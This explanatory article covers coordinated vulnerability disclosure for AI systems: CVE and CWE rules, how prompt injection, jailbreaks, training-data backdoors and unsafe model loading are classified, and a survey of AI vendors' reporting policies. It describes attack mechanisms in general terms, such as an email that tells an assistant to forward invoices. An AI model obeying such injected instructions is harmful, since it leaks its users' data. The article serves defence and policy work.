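# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for AI systems: reporting, fixing, user trust and European rules

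## What coordinated disclosure is and who takes part

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a security weakness privately to the people who can fix it, and publishing it after an agreed time. It began with ordinary software, where outsiders often notice a fault before the company that made the software does. AI companies and the researchers who test their products now use it for chatbots, coding agents and the programs that run them, though it suits some failures better than others.

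Much of the vocabulary comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has passed vulnerability reports between researchers and companies since 1988. Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) wrote down its experience in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which CERT/CC now updates online. They describe CVD as a loop in which everyone who knows about a vulnerability keeps asking what to do about it and who else needs to know, until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell.

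### What counts as a vulnerability

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Because the policy can be implicit, a mail service has a vulnerability if strangers can read its customers' messages, even if no written rule forbids it. The cause may be a coding error, a design decision, a careless setting, or an interaction between two systems that neither maker expected. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability. Finders often write a small one, called a proof of concept, to show that the problem is real.

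CERT/CC also distinguishes a product, such as Windows 11, from an instance of it, such as one company's server running Windows 11. CVD fixes the product. Installing the fix on every machine comes later and is called vulnerability management. With a hosted service, the vendor can do both at once because it runs the system itself. Many AI models are hosted this way, so a vendor can change one overnight without customers installing anything or noticing. But if anyone can download a model, the vendor has no way to recall the copies.

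### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordination

The argument over what to do with knowledge of security weaknesses is older than computers. In the nineteenth century, locksmiths argued over whether to keep the weaknesses of locks within the trade or tell the public.

The argument for keeping vulnerabilities secret is that attackers cannot exploit what they do not know about. According to *Disclosure Choices*, a page of CERT/CC's guide, vendors also have self-interested motives, such as protecting trade secrets and avoiding bad press, and some enforce silence through non-disclosure agreements. In a milder form of secrecy, the vendor tells only its customers. This can work if the vendor can reach all of them, but the maker of a widely used or open-source program cannot. It is hard to establish how well secrecy works in general, because the evidence is hidden too. Its weakness is that someone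 else can find the same vulnerability and may have worse intentions.

Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a vulnerability at once, usually with working exploit code and sometimes before the vendor knows about the problem. Its supporters argue that customers then know what they have bought, can defend themselves and can press the vendor for a fix, while other researchers can check the finding. But until a fix exists, attackers have the same information as customers and often know better how to use it.

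Coordinated disclosure still makes vulnerabilities public, but after a delay. Its defenders say the details should wait for the fix because an attacker of modest skill can do a lot with them, while most users can do little with a bare warning. Advocates of full disclosure reply that this assumes nobody else knows about the vulnerability. Researchers do find the same vulnerability independently, and attackers have secretly exploited some before any researcher found them. Users remain exposed without knowing it during the embargo, the agreed period of silence. A vendor under no pressure may also put off the repair indefinitely.

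Deadlines are the usual answer to that last complaint. CERT/CC typically publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, and Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities, gives vendors 90 days. CERT/CC treats evidence that attackers are already using a vulnerability as a strong reason to publish sooner, because most of the reason for waiting is then gone.

Coordinated disclosure was first called "responsible disclosure", a term that grew out of a 2001 essay by Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, against the "information anarchy" of full disclosure. Microsoft later asked people to drop the term. CERT/CC avoids it because vendors call finders irresponsible for publishing before a patch exists, while finders say the same of vendors who are slow to produce one. In a separate explainer, *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, CERT/CC says that the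 reporter sets the timetable under "responsible" disclosure, while the reporter and vendor negotiate under coordinated disclosure. A fixed 90-day deadline belongs with the older practice under this distinction, although people commonly call both coordinated.

### Who takes part

The finder discovers the vulnerability, and the reporter notifies the vendor. CERT/CC treats these as separate roles, but one person usually does both. Finders may be academics, customers, professional bug hunters or, increasingly, automated tools. The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, has drawn up a *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* because AI companies may find vulnerabilities faster and in greater numbers than its existing procedures can handle.

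The vendor makes or maintains the affected product. CERT/CC uses the word for any organisation whose product or service relies on software, including software that somebody else wrote. Under this definition, if a bank buys a chatbot for its website, both the bank and the company that built the chatbot are vendors.

A coordinator is a neutral body that passes reports between finders and vendors. CERT/CC is one, and many countries have a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) that does the same work. CERT/CC suggests turning to a coordinator when a vendor has not replied for about two weeks, when several vendors share the problem, when the finder wants to stay anonymous, or when finder and vendor disagree about whether the vulnerability exists. However, CERT/CC turns away some valid reports because the severity is low or its staff are busy.

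Users are also affected, because they are still using the product while the problem is being fixed. CERT/CC calls those who must install a patch or take some other protective step "deployers", and they usually learn of the problem last.

### From discovery to publication

The most current official account of the process is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the US National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Together with the CERT Guide, it gives roughly the following sequence.

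Coordinated disclosure starts when someone discovers that a product can do something it should not. CISA advises vendors to permit a wide range of testing but to let finders exploit a problem only as far as needed to confirm it, which rules out copying or deleting data. The finder then decides whether to report the problem, publish it at once or do nothing.

*Report.* The finder looks for the vendor's vulnerability disclosure policy, a public statement of how to report, what is in scope and what the finder can expect in return. In a useful report, the finder identifies the exact software or model version, explains how they found the problem, includes a proof of concept and describes what an attacker could achieve. They should also mention any fixed date, such as that of a conference talk. CISA suggests that vendors acknowledge reports within a set time, such as two to three business days.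 It also suggests keeping reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident.

During *triage*, the vendor checks whether the report is valid and then how urgent it is. CERT/CC stresses that, to validate a report, the vendor needs to know only that the problem is a vulnerability and that the report gives enough information to act on. A full understanding of the cause comes later.

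*Fix.* Engineers trace the cause and prepare a patch. If they cannot remove the weakness, they prepare a mitigation that makes it harder to exploit. CERT/CC warns against fixing only the behaviour that the proof of concept triggers, because other routes to the same vulnerability may stay open. CISA recommends searching the product for other vulnerabilities of the same class and letting the finder test the fix before release.

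*Publication.* On the agreed date, the vendor releases the fix, and vendor and finder each publish an advisory. CISA asks that advisories include the affected versions, the root cause, the severity, any known exploitation and the steps customers should take. It advises against silent fixes, in which a vendor repairs the vulnerability without mentioning it, because far fewer customers install an update when they don't know what it is for.

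The risk continues after the advisory is published because the fix still has to be installed. CERT/CC calls its own version of the disclosure sequence very idealised. In practice, vendors stop answering, details leak, and cases with many parties take longer even when the vulnerability is simple.

### Standards and identifiers

Two international standards guide vendors in coordinated disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports about potential vulnerabilities and publishing information about their repair (ISO/IEC, 2018). ISO/IEC 30111 covers how to process and remediate reported vulnerabilities inside the company (ISO/IEC, 2019). Both address vendors, but revisions with wider scopes are under way. ISO/IEC registered a new edition of the disclosure standard in October 2025 for "anyone who practices vulnerability disclosure", and closed a comment period on a working draft of the handling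 standard in February 2026. The standards are voluntary, although European law is making parts of the practice mandatory.

Almost every advisory includes a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID, a unique public identifier that lets a finder, a vendor and a customer confirm they mean the same vulnerability. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the IDs, each within an agreed scope. Many are vendors covering their own products; others are CSIRTs, research groups or companies that run bug bounties, which pay for valid reports. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, in force since August 2026, a vulnerability must involve exploitable harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, this means an attacker can read data, change it or stop the system working. There is disagreement over how far this covers failures of AI models.

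A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) entry names a type of mistake. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a weakness as an underlying condition that can occur in many products, and a vulnerability as a specific instance of it in one of them. CWE-770, for example, covers programs that set no limit on the resources a request can use up. A hundred products with that mistake could have a hundred CVE IDs but share one CWE entry. Developers use the list to see which mistakes recur and to avoid them earlier, when that is cheaper.

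The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. The score comes with a short string of codes that records the judgements behind it. CISA describes these judgements as an estimate of technical impact and likelihood of exploitation. The score helps customers decide what to patch first, but it does not measure how much a particular system matters to their business.

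### The layers of an AI system

An AI product is several pieces of technology stacked on one another, and the location of a weakness largely decides who can repair it.

The model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model responds. No programmer wrote them, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. As a result, it was unclear whom CERT/CC should notify when it published a notice about classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. An attacker can make such a classifier give a wrong answer by altering the input in the right way. The people who devised gradient descent had not deployed the vulnerable products, and CERT/CC had no easy way to tell which products contained such a classifier.

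The serving framework is the software that loads the model's weights onto a computer and answers requests. Most of its weaknesses are familiar from other software. For example, if the program does not check the file names in a request, an outsider may be able to overwrite files on the server and take control of it. A vendor can usually fix such weaknesses with a normal patch.

The application builds the model into a product and connects it to data and tools, such as a mailbox, a browser or a company's files. The characteristic weakness of this layer is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an AI system will read it and the system follows the instructions it contains. For example, an assistant that summarises incoming email might read a message containing an instruction to forward recent invoices to an outside address. If the assistant does so, the attacker has stolen data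 by sending an email. Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model takes in its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them.

The supply chain is everything the vendor takes from elsewhere, including training data, code libraries and models. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when the file is opened, so a developer who downloads and opens a tampered model may give an attacker control of their machine.

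A jailbreak is a user input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, and the two can use similar wording, but they harm different people. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot is working against the developer's rules, and any harm falls on third parties or the developer. In the email example of prompt injection, the user has done nothing wrong and loses the invoices.

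Coordinated disclosure was developed for ordinary code, and four features of AI systems make it harder to apply. First, the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so a vendor who fails once to reproduce a finder's example has not shown that the report is wrong. Second, vendors often cannot patch a model the way they patch code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in its early study *Securing AI* that repairs often fix the flaw only partly while adding expense or reducing performance. Third, one flaw can affect many vendors, because they build on the same models and train them by similar methods, and a finder may have no list of whom to tell. Fourth, many harmful behaviours, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice in response to an honest question, are not security breaches.

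## Deciding whether an AI failure counts as a vulnerability

Someone who makes an AI system misbehave has to decide what kind of failure they have found before reporting it. If it is a vulnerability, the vendor's security team probably has a procedure for it, and the problem may get a CVE ID. Other kinds of failure may need a different reporting channel and may have no agreed name. The vendor has to make the same decision when the report arrives, and has more at stake.

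The ID also helps people who never see the report. Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, written for the security company Zafran, explains that defenders use CVE IDs to match advisories, scanners and patches from different suppliers. Without an ID, researchers describe one problem under several names, scanners are not set up to look for it, and customers may not notice that they are exposed. This is a good reason to want IDs for AI failures, but it does not settle which failures qualify.

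### The CVE Program's test

The CVE Program gives two definitions of a vulnerability. One requires exploitable harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The other, like CERT/CC's, requires only that someone can violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The two usually cover the same flaws in ordinary software, but they can differ for AI. For example, a developer's ban on explaining how to make nerve gas is a policy, but a user can break it without accessing or altering anyone's data or stopping the system from working.

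The organisations that assign IDs (CNAs) rely on more specific rules. A condition should count as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or making the target less available. If a vendor decides that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists, which matters for AI because many weaknesses have no complete fix. If a CNA has looked into a case in good faith and still cannot decide, it should assign an ID so that people can discuss the problem under one name.

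The rules mention AI by name only once. A CNA must not assign or refuse an ID solely because of the type of technology, such as AI or cloud services. A vendor therefore cannot refuse a request just because the fault is in an AI product.

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, gets the first chance to decide whether a problem is a vulnerability. If the problem is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide. If the Root finds that it is a vulnerability, it directs another CNA to assign the ID. If the problem is still private and the vendor sees no vulnerability, the finder must use a dispute procedure. Since August 2026, CNAs must also offer a way to request an ID without terms that would hinder assigning it or publishing the record. A vendor that offers only a restrictive route loses its right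 to decide first.

All this governs IDs and nothing else. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, has a definition of its own.

### Five cases

The rules contain no worked examples from AI, so applying them takes some judgement.

Unsafe loading of a model file is easy to classify as a vulnerability. In February 2026 the AI security company HiddenLayer published a report on one such flaw, CVE-2026-3071, in Flair, an open-source library for processing language. Flair's function for loading a language model called another library, PyTorch, with a protective setting switched off, so PyTorch fell back on pickle, a file format that can carry code. Anyone who got a Flair user to open a tampered model could therefore run code on that user's computer. This case is clear because the attacker gains access and the mistake is in a specific function of a specific product.

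Prompt injection that leaks data also passes the test, at least when customers install the product themselves. GitLab is a platform where programmers store code and track tasks, which it calls issues. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, according to CVE-2024-3303, a record in GCVE's *CWE 1427* listing. Like any other record, it gives the versions covered, from 16.0 onwards, and the three releases that are no longer affected.

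Keller nevertheless says that prompt injection typically gets no CVE ID, because it concerns a system's behaviour and not a discrete defect that a vendor can patch. His example is seven issues in ChatGPT that attackers might have used to leak personal data. His reason does not fit the rules, which explicitly cover behaviours and do not require a fix. A likelier reason for some of the missing IDs is that the vendor hosts the software itself. Under its CVE assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) generally assigns IDs for software that it distributes and generally does not assign them for problems on its own servers. The CVE Program allows IDs for hosted services and has a special tag for them, but a vendor has less reason to issue an ID when customers have nothing to install.

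Most jailbreaks don't qualify as vulnerabilities, because a CNA should not count the ability to get around "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as one. A model's training to refuse fits that description well, since developers know it will sometimes fail. The rule makes exceptions for a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and for a specific vulnerability in its implementation. For instance, if users could switch off a chatbot's safety filter by changing one field in a request, a finder could reasonably ask for an ID for that mistake. A jailbreak would also qualify if it exposed something the user had no right to see, such as another customer's conversations.

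A user who gets a forbidden answer through a jailbreak has usually gained no access to the system or to anyone else's data. This weakens the argument that every jailbreak violates an implicit security policy. If every rule about content were a security policy, a chatbot that broke a rule against swearing would have a vulnerability.

A poisoned model is harder to classify. By adding crafted examples to a model's training data, an attacker can plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. An image classifier might recognise every stop sign except those with a small yellow sticker. Under the rules, general-purpose malicious code must not count as a vulnerability, but a product that someone has modified to be malicious may count as one. A CNA can therefore assign an ID if an attacker corrupts a well-known model. A harmful model that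 the attacker builds from scratch and uploads under a new name looks more like ordinary malware. Because the rule for modified products uses the word "may", two CNAs could reach opposite decisions about the same model without either breaking the rule.

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a model. When a chatbot invents a court case, nobody has exploited anything, so there is no vulnerability, even if a lawyer cites the case and faces serious consequences. But a product that acts on a model's output without checking it has a weakness, which an attacker who can influence the output may be able to exploit. The CVE ID would then be for the product's missing check.

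### Whether a model itself can be vulnerable

The clear cases involve a weakness in ordinary software. People disagree more about whether a trained model can be the vulnerable product.

The fullest argument against giving IDs to models is NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. NVIDIA makes AI chips and much of the software that runs on them. It describes a model as a file of numbers that other programs load and use, and asks two questions about any proposed ID:

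- Has the model failed at its job of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that breaks a security property?
- Is the problem particular to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it, or does it only repeat that all models are open to a certain kind of attack?

NVIDIA thinks the answers almost always count against assigning an ID. It compares the model to a database behind a badly written website. An attacker may be able to extract secrets by typing commands into the site's search box, but the database is working as designed. The website's developers should have stopped those commands from reaching it.

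NVIDIA reasons about attacks on models in the same way. If someone copies a model by sending it a huge number of queries, the service should have limited the queries or given less detailed answers. If a jailbreak works, the application should have caught it. If opening a model file runs hidden code, the fault is in the file format or the program that opened it. The one unclear case for NVIDIA is deliberate poisoning, because the backdoor is in a particular set of weights, which users can identify and stop using. Even then, NVIDIA would often prefer to rely on checks of where a model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it.

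An early case supports NVIDIA's position. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) discusses CVE-2019-20634, which concerned Proofpoint's email filter and was part of the first CVE case to arise from a machine-learning model. An attacker who collected enough of the scores the filter gave to messages could train a copy of it and use the copy to work out which messages would get through. The remedy was to reveal less information, which changed the product around the model but not the model itself. CVE IDs were not assigned consistently, though. In 2019 CERT/CC also published a notice about a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector, and that problem never received a CVE ID.

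The comparison with databases works less well for prompt injection. Web developers can reliably stop a database from treating a visitor's text as a command, but people who build on language models have no equally reliable defense.

Under the CVE Program's rules, when products are vulnerable because of how they use another product, each known one gets its own ID if there is a secure way to use that other product. Otherwise, a single ID covers them all. NVIDIA's position assumes that a secure way exists. If no application could use a certain model safely, the rule would seem to favour one ID for the shared problem. NVIDIA could reply that an application can always limit what it lets the model do, for example by not giving it access to private files.

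Application developers also can't apply some defences themselves. NVIDIA names differential privacy as a protection against models leaking their training data, and says it belongs at the system level. But differential privacy usually means adding noise during training, which only the model's maker can do.

A failure can count as a vulnerability even when the model is working as designed, since a bad design can itself be a vulnerability. CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, from April 2026, treats a weakness as potentially insecure behaviour, whether it comes from the design, the code, the configuration or the data. On this view, it makes little difference that nobody wrote the model's weights by hand.

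NVIDIA makes a stronger case when it questions whether an ID would be useful. Users learn almost nothing from a notice that their model is open to jailbreaks, because they could receive the same notice about every other model.

In a 2021 thought experiment, *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, Jonathan Spring and colleagues asked what would follow if flaws in machine-learning algorithms and trained models had CVE IDs. They worked through the stages of handling a vulnerability, from discovery to response, and saw better communication as the main benefit. Academics had published many attacks on machine learning but had no clear way to reach the people who ran the affected systems. A shared identifier might connect the two groups.

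That benefit is easier to imagine for a flaw in one trained model, which has a name and a maker, than for a flaw in an algorithm. A CVE record must name at least one affected product, and CERT/CC could not easily have named one for its notice about gradient descent.

### Flaws as a wider class

Cattell and colleagues think the security definition leaves out too much. Many of the failures people complain about, such as biased decisions, do not compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. They propose a parallel process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, for flaws, which they define as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope set by the model's makers. Others use "flaw" for any behaviour that breaks a safety, security or other policy for the system. Both definitions cover much more than vulnerabilities.

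The process depends on the model card, a document in which developers describe a model and its intended uses. Cattell and colleagues want vendors to extend the card to the whole system and to state as precisely as they can what the system is intended to do. The vendor of an image generator might promise pictures that are suitable for children and free of demographic bias. The vendor of a malware detector might promise that it will wrongly flag no more than one harmless file in a thousand and miss no more than one malicious file in ten. The card's section on scope lists known problems that the vendor does not expect to resolve in the next year.

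The finder submits one or more inputs and the outputs the model should not have given, and argues that these outputs violate the card. The vendor checks whether the examples support the report, and then whether the behaviour is in scope and breaks the stated intent. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel. Once a report is accepted, automated tests rerun the examples on later versions, because a flaw that disappears in one version can return in another.

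Everyone expects a model to make mistakes, so the number of failures matters when deciding whether they count as a vulnerability. One bad message getting past a spam filter is unremarkable, and even thousands may only call for an update to the filter's training data. But a simple method for getting any message past the filter is worth reporting.

One objection is that vendors would write the standard by which others judge them, so a vendor that promises less would face fewer valid reports. In Cattell and colleagues' examples, Meta published an extensive card for its Llama 2 model, while Mistral's card for a base model, meant for others to build on, was too sparse for the process to work. To address this, Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope if enough people use the model for it, even if the vendor never mentioned it, but they don't say how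 many people are enough. The clause covers popular uses that a vendor did not foresee, but it does less about a vendor that makes no promises about quality.

Statistical evidence is also easy to cherry-pick. A finder can collect the twenty worst answers out of a million, and a vendor can dismiss a sound report by citing data that nobody else can see. The panel is meant to deal with both problems, since it could examine a vendor's confidential data without publishing it. Cattell and colleagues admit that taking the final say away from the vendor is a large departure from the way CNAs work, but note that the CVE Program already has Roots to settle disputes, and that Bugcrowd and HackerOne, which run bug bounties for other companies, have appeals or mediation. Vendors have agreed to those arrangements, but they would still have to be persuaded to let outsiders rule on whether a model is politically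 biased, especially when one stated aim conflicts with another.

NVIDIA could accept most of this proposal. Both sides agree that bias and ordinary errors do not belong on the CVE list. NVIDIA would leave them to application design, while Cattell and colleagues want a place where outsiders can report them and get an answer.

### What the CVE Program's working groups have advised

Since August 2024, the CVE Program has been trying to decide which AI failures count as vulnerabilities. According to Keller, specialists in AI and vulnerabilities formed its AI Working Group that month. In December, a member of the CVE Board (2024), which oversees the programme, pressed for clear limits because they feared that outside organisations would otherwise define AI vulnerabilities inconsistently.

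The group published a blog post on the subject on 18 February 2025 and asked CNAs and others working on AI for comments (CVE Board, 2025). By that summer, it had collected existing AI-related CVEs as examples and begun a playbook for deciding which reports should receive IDs (CVE Board, 2025).

By October the group had a draft to show the CVE Board (2025). The draft was for organisations that release products containing AI, and it focused on unsafe model loading and prompt injection. The group stressed that most issues arise in the applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's view but allows for more exceptions. Board members discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. They had not yet chosen between a white paper and a blog post.

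Keller says one of the group's early conclusions is that prompt injection that only gets past a detector generally should not receive a CVE ID, but prompt injection that exposes personal data or reveals hidden functionality can. This would help a finder with a borderline case. The test is what the attacker achieves, which fits the general rules. Similar wording can therefore be a nuisance in a chatbot with no access to anything and a vulnerability in an assistant that reads its user's email.

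A sister group has worked on the CWE list of common mistakes. The list's entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that means the language model cannot distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. GitLab's vulnerability is recorded under this entry.

According to the guidance in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing, a different entry may be needed if the root cause is a jailbreak, sensitive information that the developer put into the prompt by accident, or a third-party source that the product should not have trusted. Indirect prompt injection, one of the most worrying forms of prompt injection, may therefore belong under another entry, because it can rely on such a source when the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email.

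This is partly because "prompt injection" names an attack, while a CWE entry is supposed to name the mistake that makes an attack possible. The CWE program acknowledges that the two are still hard to separate in AI. Only four of the 17 weaknesses in CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* are specific to AI. The other 13, such as missing checks on who may use a function, also occur in software without AI.

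### Why the counts differ

Because the definition is unsettled, counts of AI vulnerabilities differ widely. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) found four AI-related CVEs in 2024, all involving prompt injection, and 13 in 2025 by the time it was written. Another security company, Wallarm, had counted more than 400, a figure that Fluency Security disputes.

The largest of these totals comes from *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), which examined about 128,000 CVEs disclosed from 2021 to 2025. Maugeri built a system of several AI agents in which one proposed a label for each record and another criticised that label. The three labels were "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" for conventional vulnerabilities in the software that AI depends on, and "Adversarial AI" for attacks on AI itself. The system then matched the adversarial cases to attack types listed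 by NIST, the US standards institute.

| Category | Share of all CVEs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI Supply Chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related | 1.57% | 2,010 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated from Maugeri's percentages and cover the whole period, so they average roughly 400 a year. About two thirds of the AI-related records describe conventional vulnerabilities. Disclosures of adversarial vulnerabilities increased from 2024, but some of NIST's attack types hardly appear.

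Most of the gap between the counts comes from what each analyst chose to include. Fluency Security looked for vulnerabilities in AI frameworks and their implementations and left out secondary products, such as WordPress plugins with AI features. Maugeri included the whole supply chain. Analysts have also had to devise their own filters because there was no official label for AI-related records. In May 2025 the CVE Board (2025) heard that the AI Working Group was still arranging a meeting to define such tags. Dates add a little more confusion, since GitLab's vulnerability has a 2024 number but its record was published in February 2025.

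Fluency Security's figure is probably too low even for a narrow definition, since Maugeri's adversarial category alone averages more than 130 records a year. Maugeri's figure also needs some caution, because AI-related records are so rare that small errors matter a lot. If the system wrongly labelled one in every 200 unrelated records as adversarial, it would produce about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the whole category contains. Maugeri recommends using more capable language models and reading the full advisories as well as the CVE entries.

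These counts don't measure how often AI systems fail, because most jailbreaks don't qualify for an ID and many problems in hosted services never receive one.

### Where else to record a failure

Three public collections cover some of what the CVE list leaves out. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm involving AI. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) classifies failures of AI systems and has assessed open-source models. MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI, so it suits a new method of attack better than a fault in one product. When Cattell and colleagues reviewed the three in 2024, none had a way to coordinate disclosure or let vendors respond. A finder should therefore tell the vendor before submitting to any of these collections.

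| Type of failure | Is a CVE ID likely? | Where else to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a model file runs hidden code | Yes, for the software that loads it | ATLAS, if the technique is new |
| Prompt injection leaks data from software that customers install | Yes | ATLAS for the technique, AVID for the failure |
| Prompt injection leaks data from a hosted service | Possible, but the vendor may decline | AVID, or the AI Incident Database if the press reports harm |
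| Jailbreak that produces forbidden content | No, unless it also gives access or reveals a specific fault in a safeguard | AVID, or ATLAS for a new technique |
| Backdoor planted in an existing model | Possible, at the CNA's discretion | AVID and ATLAS |
| Hallucination | No | AI Incident Database if it caused harm, AVID if it is systematic |
| Biased output | No | AVID, or the AI Incident Database if it caused harm |

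## What AI companies accept from outside researchers

Many AI companies publish no way for outside researchers to report a failure. Others accept reports of leaked customer data but not of jailbreaks, or pay for jailbreak reports only if the researcher first signs a non-disclosure agreement.

### Choices in setting up a programme

The simplest disclosure programme is a monitored email address. Vendors can also take reports through a web form or a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Many explain how to report a vulnerability in a file called security.txt on their website, where researchers and automated tools look for it. An AI vendor also has to decide whether reports about a model's behaviour go to its security team, because the engineers who patch its servers usually can't retrain its models.

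The vendor sets the scope, meaning which products finders may test and which failures it will consider. It can describe failures by their result, such as access to another customer's data, or by the attack, such as prompt injection. Describing failures by result suits a finder with a new technique, who only has to show what an attacker would gain.

Paying for reports brings in more of them, including more bad ones. In October 2026, Google suspended the bounty for its open-source software until 2027 because of a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google handles flaws closely linked to its AI products under a different programme. By July, GitHub had already split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub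 restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). A private scheme is easier to manage, but it excludes outsiders who happen to find a serious flaw.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. Companies' terms on when finders may publish vary widely. Accepting a bounty can mean accepting a ban on discussing the flaw, so finders should read the terms before submitting a report.

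The last choice is whether to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against finders who follow the rules.

### A survey of 264 vendors

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) is the first systematic study of how AI companies make these choices. It covers 264 vendors, each counted once, from product lists in nine AI categories compiled by the market research company Gartner. They include model developers, makers of chatbots and coding assistants, and data science platforms, but not companies that merely put a chatbot on their website.

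Piao and colleagues looked for each vendor's policy in security.txt files, on the main bounty platforms and on the web, then checked the vendor's own site. They found 168 policy documents and divided each into standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. For the 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI, they split the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The team used archived copies to see how the policies had changed.

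Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reports. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The remaining 21 vendors gave only an email address or something similar. Among model providers, 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that many AI vendors are young companies that put growth ahead of security procedures, and that outsiders may find data science platforms harder to reach and attack.

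Only 18% of vendors mentioned AI risks in their policies, though 48% of model providers did. Policies that mentioned AI risks were also more complete. For example, 65% of them included a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the policies that did not mention AI.

Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies declared each kind of failure in or out of scope. In the table below, model extraction means copying a model or its secrets by querying it. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model give a wrong answer.

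| Kind of failure | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 27% for jailbreaking means three of the eleven policies that mention it, or about 1% of all the vendors in the sample. Piao and colleagues give two different figures for hallucination (17% and 14%) and for harmful output (45% and 42%). Their counts support 14% and 45%.

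Vendors were most willing to accept reports of failures defined by the security goal an attacker defeats, such as keeping customers' data separate. Policies put these in scope 91% of the time. They also often accepted reports of model extraction, probably because it threatens the vendor's own intellectual property. Vendors were much less willing to accept reports of harmful answers, which mostly harm other people. A less cynical explanation is that a security team knows how to confirm a data leak but may have no agreed way to decide whether an answer is harmful enough to count.

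Thirty-three bug bounty programs published their rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty offered the same rewards as for other vulnerabilities, nine offered more for AI vulnerabilities than for most others of similar severity, and four offered less. None offered more for an AI vulnerability than for the most serious traditional one.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors (17%) told finders what to do with AI reports. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the travel site Skyscanner, encouraged such reports and explained how they would judge them. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, mostly added AI products or attacks to their existing lists. The other eight, which then included OpenAI, sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing.

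The largest group was the 115 silent vendors (44%), whose policies did not mention AI. These vendors may still act on a report of an AI vulnerability. For example, the policy for the coding tool Cursor had no AI terms, but Cursor's vendor had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Forty-nine of the silent vendors used platforms whose submission forms had categories for AI vulnerabilities, although this did not guarantee that the vendor would accept the report.

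Of the 103 vendors classed as restrictive (39%), 96 had no reporting channel at all. The other seven expressly refused AI reports, though one of them, the Brazilian bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary. "Restrictive" is a harsh label for a small company that has never written a policy, but someone who finds a flaw there is in much the same position as with a company that refuses reports.

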